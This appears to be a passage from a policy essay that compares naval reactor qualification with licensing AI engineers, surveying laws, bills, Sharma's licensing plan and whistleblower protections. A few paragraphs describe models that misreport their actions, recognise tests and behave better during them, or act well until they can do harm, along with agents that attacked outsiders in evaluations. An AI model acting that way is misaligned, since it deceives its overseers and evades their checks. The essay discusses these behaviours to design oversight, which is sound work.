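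None of these margins applies to stolen or published weights. A naval operator who leaves the service cannot take the reactor along, but a copied model can run without the company's watch, limits or monitors. Companies that publish their weights choose to give up these controls. A qualification regime can govern only the copies that qualified people hold, so it would be most useful for models that a company keeps closed and protects well.

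A chief executive could create a strong technical authority inside one company tomorrow and take an engineer off reserved actions the same day, but no such authority covers the whole industry. If one developer removes an engineer for hiding alarms, that engineer can go to work for another developer, which may never learn the reason for the removal.

AI companies also have less reason than reactor owners to police one another. In 1979 most American power companies had regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing methods or criticising a neighbour. AI companies compete for the same customers, and one company's accident may send business to the others. A company that reports a training fault could also reveal its training methods. Still, INPO survived when electricity companies began to compete in the 1990s, which suggests that competition makes such a body harder to run, but not impossible.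 A disaster bad enough to bring restrictions on every developer would give AI companies a shared interest, but it would be better to create one beforehand, for example with a common compensation fund like the one reactor owners have.

The hardest difference to address is that a model may conceal its faults. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators because its designers had wired it to the power supply instead of a sensor for the valve's position. Engineers could fix that by adding the sensor. A model's written reasoning is also an indirect signal, and errors like the one in Anthropic's reward code may make that signal less reliable. Unlike a valve, a capable model may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

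Training can still teach people not to rely on a single instrument. The operators at Three Mile Island had other evidence of the leak, including a drain pipe that reached 285°F and a flooded basement, but explained it away. An AI engineer could compare the model's account with network traffic, file changes and the findings of other monitors. These checks help catch a model that misreports what it did, but are much less useful against one that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm. Detecting the second kind requires better science, and a company that lacks it should limit what the model can access, however well qualified its staff are.

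### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology usually concern weapons and treaties more than operators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of the atom, strategy between rival states, international agencies, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic safety mostly concern civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance, and Hatz describes them as quite optimistic.

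Several of these works propose that AI developers run their companies more like nuclear plants. Their recommendations include giving a single outside body a clear mandate to audit companies, and requiring developers to show in advance that their work keeps certain risks below a set threshold. Others recommend that companies decide beforehand which events they must report as incidents. The accident at Three Mile Island supports this last idea, because the warning from Davis-Besse never became an instruction.

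In the War on the Rocks article *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, two naval officers want one officer to answer for the Navy's AI weapons and to control training and who may join the programme. Operators would study basic AI theory and then a particular system, following the pattern of nuclear training, and would learn not to trust an algorithm blindly. The officers doubt that rigid procedures would work in battle, where shutting down an AI system might not be the safest choice. However, their main aim is to get AI weapons into service sooner, and Rickover's success at building submarines quickly is a separate precedent from his safety record.

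In Hatz's review, critics of comparing AI with nuclear technology repeatedly point out that AI is software, moves faster, belongs largely to private firms and is harder to monitor, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because it supplies concepts, helps people foresee what will fail and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. That is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to adopt a particular rule. Anyone who wants to apply naval watchstanding rules to AI engineers needs to show that the relevant parts of the two jobs are alike. Hatz also notes that researchers cannot rerun history with one thing changed, a problem that affects the evidence from INPO and NASA too.

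Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One of her objections is that much of the harm from AI would come after a model is released, when people use it to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons, whereas nuclear weapons are never released to the public. This also limits the naval comparison. Only the people who run a submarine's reactor can misuse it, while a released model has millions of users whom no company has examined. Qualified engineers could decide more carefully whether to release a model and could watch for abuse, but they could not supervise every user. The naval regime fits training runs, safety tests and internal agents much better than it fits public use.

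Gibbons does find the analogy useful in one respect, because she sees a similar danger in giving one person so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people. Her concern seems to conflict with Rickover's demand that one person answer for everything.

The conflict is smaller in practice. NASA's team found that critical decisions at Naval Reactors needed the agreement of the project manager and all the relevant technical managers, and that staff had to bring any disagreement to the director. An AI company could require several people to agree before it releases a model or starts a dangerous run, so that any one of them could block the decision. One named executive would still be accountable for the decision to go ahead.

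## Who could license or bar AI engineers

The NRC can bar a person from the whole civil nuclear industry, a power no authority has over AI engineers. Its rule on deliberate misconduct covers employees and contractors, whether or not they hold an operator's licence. After workers found the hole in the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse, the NRC used the rule to ban several former employees from nuclear work for up to five years, though an administrative board later overturned one of the bans. A government could similarly bar people from AI work without first licensing everyone. But a ban comes only after misconduct and doesn't show that the remaining people are competent.

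### What the law asks of individuals now

The competence rule in the European Union's AI Act applies more to people who use AI systems than to those who train frontier models. An organisation that uses a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. With some exceptions, two such people must separately confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it. The organisation decides who is competent, and the Act prescribes no examination.

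Companies must also give their staff adequate "AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a request that governments encourage such training. It also proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for most uses. Neither change would bring Europe closer to qualifying the engineers who build models.

China does more to name the people responsible and to exclude offenders. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to name someone responsible for security. Operators of critical infrastructure must also check the backgrounds of that person and of staff in key posts, and regularly train and test their employees. Anyone the police penalise for hacking or supplying hacking tools is barred from key network posts for five years, and anyone criminally convicted of it is barred for life. Companies that register an algorithm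 with the government also name a person responsible for its security. These rules are closer to the naval regime than anything in Europe, but they concern network security in general. The requirements for background checks, training and testing cover an AI developer only if the state treats it as critical infrastructure.

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" systems. It also requires large foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative, who answers to officials but does not have to know how to train a model.

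California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 place duties on large developers, but none of them licenses individual AI engineers. Engineers can be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law, but only after they commit a crime. In January 2026, for example, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing the company's AI trade secrets.

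CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. No AI company is known to require its engineers to pass anything like a naval qualification, so a bill that did would impose a new requirement.

### Named people in the 2026 bills

The main duties in the three frontier AI bills now before Congress also apply to companies and models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, covers developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure their model weights, respond to serious incidents and decide whether to use a model internally.

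The bill would have the government review the technical qualifications of auditors, not engineers. A private body that wants a licence to assess the largest developers would have to submit the qualifications of everyone who will do the work. The government would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the body's methods obsolete. A certificate for engineers could lapse on the same ground, which would solve part of the problem of outdated knowledge.

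Officials might be able to add a rule for engineers without a new law. The bill directs them to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and to review those requirements every year. A framework must describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, and officials could reasonably ask who is allowed to take dangerous actions. A company might challenge such a rule in court as going beyond what Congress intended.

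*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the later versions of the bills. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It would license the model but let the company choose the people who work on it. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

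That last power offers the best opportunity to introduce a qualification rule, because an official who can decide how much oversight a company needs will soon have to decide who is fit to provide it. The bill is still a draft. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), its sponsors want comments on the text and intend it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. A state could therefore try licensing engineers even if Congress did not.

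### Sharma's plan for a licensed profession

The fullest proposal for licensing is Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, argues that much of the harm from AI begins with bad engineering that companies reward. In 2020, developers built hundreds of AI tools to help with Covid-19, some in under a month. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools, and judged almost none fit for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some.

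Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. Academic researchers and volunteers on open-source projects would not, because they do not offer a service to the public. A federal board would decide harder cases, such as whether compiling training data or testing a model counts as AI engineering. It could also create tiers of licence, much as nurse practitioners were allowed to take over some of doctors' work. Sharma suggests drawing half the board's members from outside the profession.

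The research exemption is poorly suited to frontier AI. AISI's staff would not have needed a licence to run the tests in which agents attacked outsiders, and OpenAI's staff could have argued that their evaluations were also research.

The board and the professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma would model these on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts worked on that manual for six years, testing drafts in practice and inviting public criticism. ChatGPT is only four years old, so AI standards that took six years to write would describe models that nobody used any more. Psychiatrists have updated their manual many times since, and an AI board would have to rely almost entirely on such updates.

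A licence would also change how courts treat engineers' work. American judges have generally refused to hear malpractice claims against programmers, partly because programmers have no licensing laws or enforceable code of ethics. With licensing, courts would judge engineers by what competent colleagues customarily do. An engineer who followed a minority view could still meet that standard if responsible experts supported the view. Sharma expects employers to buy malpractice insurance for their engineers, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a reason not to order risky shortcuts.

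Judging engineers by custom protects careful ones from a jury's hindsight, but it also protects engineers when their whole profession is wrong. Evaluators commonly gave agents open internet access in July 2026, so a malpractice court would probably have excused AISI's staff. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that the standard suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has not agreed on its methods. Sharma replies that these are the reasons to create a profession, which would force engineers to agree on some methods.

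Colleagues or members of the public could complain to the board, which would investigate and hold a hearing, with a right of appeal. The board could censure or fine an engineer, order more training, restrict them to certain kinds of work, or suspend or revoke the licence. Losing a federal licence would end a career in commercial AI anywhere in the country, but under Sharma's definition the engineer could still do academic research or contribute to an open-source model.

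Sharma would hold whoever gives final approval responsible for every part of an AI product, from the choice of data to the search for dangerous behaviour. The precedent comes from the 1981 collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved a dangerous design change, assuming that a colleague would check it. The American Society of Civil Engineers ruled that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it, and Missouri revoked two engineers' licences. Rickover would have agreed with the society. But a competent engineer could have checked the walkways' connections by calculation, while nobody can check every part of a frontier model, so the rule would be fairer if it applied to a single reserved action, such as a change to the reward code.

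Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI* reports that a witness mentioned the idea to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), was not sure that the plan was feasible yet. A reader replied that doctors and lawyers are spread across the country and meet the public, while AI developers cluster in a few places and can work in secret, so their peers and neighbours would rarely see malpractice. This is a good argument against leaving discipline to complaints, so an AI board would need the power to inspect.

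### Three ways to organise it

The civil nuclear industry qualifies people in three ways. The NRC licenses control-room operators, INPO accredits courses, and a federal rule requires each plant to run its own qualification programme for nine other groups, including maintenance electricians and chemistry technicians. NRC inspectors check the plants' programmes. The NRC first tried to rely on a policy statement endorsing INPO's accreditation, but in 1990 an appeals court ruled that Congress had told it to issue binding requirements.

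A state licence gives the most control over individuals, because nobody may do the work without one. Its requirements are also the slowest to change, since an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments. The law could reduce the delay by setting only the principles and letting the licensing board issue a brief notice for each new class of model.

An industry body can move faster, but its certificate matters only if someone requires it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, examines American stockbrokers and can bar them. It has this power because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join, and a government agency reviews its decisions. In November 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the agency had reviewed the case. A private body would therefore need a regulator's backing to bar AI engineers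 from the profession.

Insurers could instead require a certificate by refusing to cover a company whose engineers on watch lacked one. They would have little influence over a company rich enough to go without insurance. Sharma also warns that insurers' concern with cost can distort standards, as happened in medicine.

Under the third arrangement, each company would qualify its own engineers and a regulator would audit how it did so. The company could change a drill the week a new model arrived. But it would be judging people it urgently needed, and a person who failed could go to work for a competitor. The regulator would have to retest a sample of those who passed, and it would need a power like the NRC's to ban people.

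The times in the table are rough estimates.

| | State licence | Industry certificate | Audited company qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to remove a person | Ends the right to do the work anywhere in the country | Strong only if a law or an insurer demands the certificate | Removes the person from one company |
| Time to change the requirements | Months or years | Weeks or months | Days or weeks |
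| Main risk of capture | Licence holders keep newcomers out | Member companies agree on an easy test | The company passes people it needs |
| Developers who publish weights | Covered until release, unless the law exempts them | Hard to reach if they need no insurance | Covered if they are large enough to audit |
| Staff abroad | Covered only if the law follows the model | Easy to recognise across borders | Covered if auditors can visit every office |

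Frontier AI involves fewer organisations than medicine, which is an advantage here. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs and thinks that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. The same may be true of examining engineers. If a company with 200 engineers needs 600 hours of examiners' time a year for its oral boards, five such companies would need 3,000 hours, or about two people's working time. Even if preparation and travel took five times as long as the boards, a dozen examiners could do the work, provided the government could find that many who own no shares in the companies.

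Published weights are a problem for all three arrangements. A licence could cover the engineers who train an open-weight model and decide to release it, but not the people who download and modify it. A ten-person team that retrained a downloaded model would also fall below the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for large developers. Sharma's plan is unclear on this point. It exempts open-source communities, but Sharma also imagines the profession forbidding the release of highly capable weights, in which case Meta could not order its engineers to publish them. A law would have to distinguish a company that releases a model from a volunteer who improves one.

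The Navy admits only citizens to its nuclear programme, apart from arrangements like the one with Australia, but AI companies depend on engineers from many countries. A 1996 American law denies federal professional licences to many noncitizens, with an exception for people whose visa is tied to the job. Congress would need to check that the exception covered the engineers it wanted to license, including those working in London.

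### Objections to licensing

Sharma takes seriously the charge that licensing mainly protects people who already have a licence. A profession can lower its own standards, fail to enforce them, or keep newcomers out. State medical boards have often failed to enforce their standards because they lack staff and money. Sharma proposes a well-funded board with outside members, open hearings, and perhaps enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

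Sharma also relies on antitrust law as a safeguard. In 2015 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission act against a board of North Carolina dentists that had driven cheaper competitors out of teeth whitening, because the state had not actively supervised the board. But Sharma wants a federal board, and antitrust law generally does not apply to federal agencies, so it would help little here and the choice of board members would matter more.

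However, a portable licence could weaken the largest companies. Sharma argues that engineers who held one could leave, start a rival company and show investors independent proof of their skill. A qualification tied to one company's training system is worth little elsewhere, so the audited company route gives employers more power over their staff than a licence would.

American licensing laws also have to respect freedom of speech. In 2017 Oregon fined Mats Järlström $500 for practising engineering without a licence, after he had criticised the timing of traffic lights and called himself an engineer. A federal court ruled in his favour the next year. In 2024 an appeals court ruled against a North Carolina drone operator who wanted to sell aerial maps without a surveyor's licence. The court saw the licensing law mainly as a rule about conduct.

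By that reasoning, a law requiring a licence to write about AI or publish a method would probably fail. A rule about who may give an agent access to live systems would be much easier to defend. A rule about publishing weights would fall somewhere between, since weights are both information and a working machine. This is another reason to qualify people for reserved actions rather than for "AI engineering" in general.

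Staff could reasonably object that a licence makes it easier to blame them for decisions that executives made. Sharma's rule about final approval would make this worse if a company had a junior engineer give the approval while executives made the real decision. The law could prevent that by making the decision to release a model a reserved action, so that the executive who makes it has to qualify too. Executives might not need to pass the same examination, but they should at least have to explain what the tests did not rule out. British financial firms already need a regulator's approval for many senior managers. The SAFE AI Act's liability for developers would also help, because victims would seek damages from the company rather than from whoever was on shift.

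Finally, a company could move the work abroad. Aviation offers a partial answer, because the Federal Aviation Administration certifies foreign repair shops that work on American aircraft. An AI law could similarly apply to anyone who takes a reserved action on a model sold in the United States. A company that wanted American customers would then gain little by moving its training runs abroad. The law would not cover a foreign developer that sold nothing in the United States or used its strongest model only internally. To cover such developers, the government would need an agreement with the other country.

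### What an engineer who refuses would need

Sharma expects a licence to help engineers say no to their employers. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean bad care, because the doctor would be committing malpractice. But a licence does not stop the hospital from dismissing a doctor who refuses, and courts do not always step in.

Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, opposed testing a children's medicine on people because it contained so much saccharin. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but it ruled against Pierce because her dispute with the company was a difference of medical opinion. Most arguments about whether a model is dangerous are also differences of opinion. An engineer who refused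 to start a training run because it broke a written standard, such as a ban on reward code that can read the model's reasoning, would have a stronger case than one who refused because the model seemed too capable.

Current AI laws protect employees who report a danger better than those who refuse to proceed. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of severe incidents. That may leave out the engineer who starts the runs. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a June draft that would have extended the leading state protections against retaliation nationwide.

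California's general labour law goes further and protects people who refuse to take part in breaking a law. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, an engineer at one of these companies could argue that an order to ignore the framework was an order to break the law. A company could narrow that protection by writing a vague framework.

Two older federal laws suggest better wording. Nuclear workers may refuse to do something that nuclear law forbids if they have told their employer why it is illegal. Truck drivers may also refuse to drive if they reasonably fear that an unsafe vehicle will seriously injure them or the public, and they have asked their employer to fix it. AI engineers need the drivers' version because much of what could go wrong with a model breaks no law. The test should be whether a competent engineer with the same information could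 have thought the danger was serious, even if it turned out not to be.

The company also needs a way to stop one mistaken engineer from blocking a project forever. It could ask a second qualified person to decide, as long as that person sees the written objection first and the regulator receives a copy.

The law should restore a dismissed engineer's unvested stock as well as lost salary, because at a company that pays mostly in stock, recovering only salary would still leave the engineer without most of their income. Engineers on work visas have even more to lose, because they normally have at most 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor or leave the United States. Few of them would refuse an order just because they might win a lawsuit two years later. A permit to stay and work until the case was decided would give them nearly the same freedom to refuse as their colleagues.
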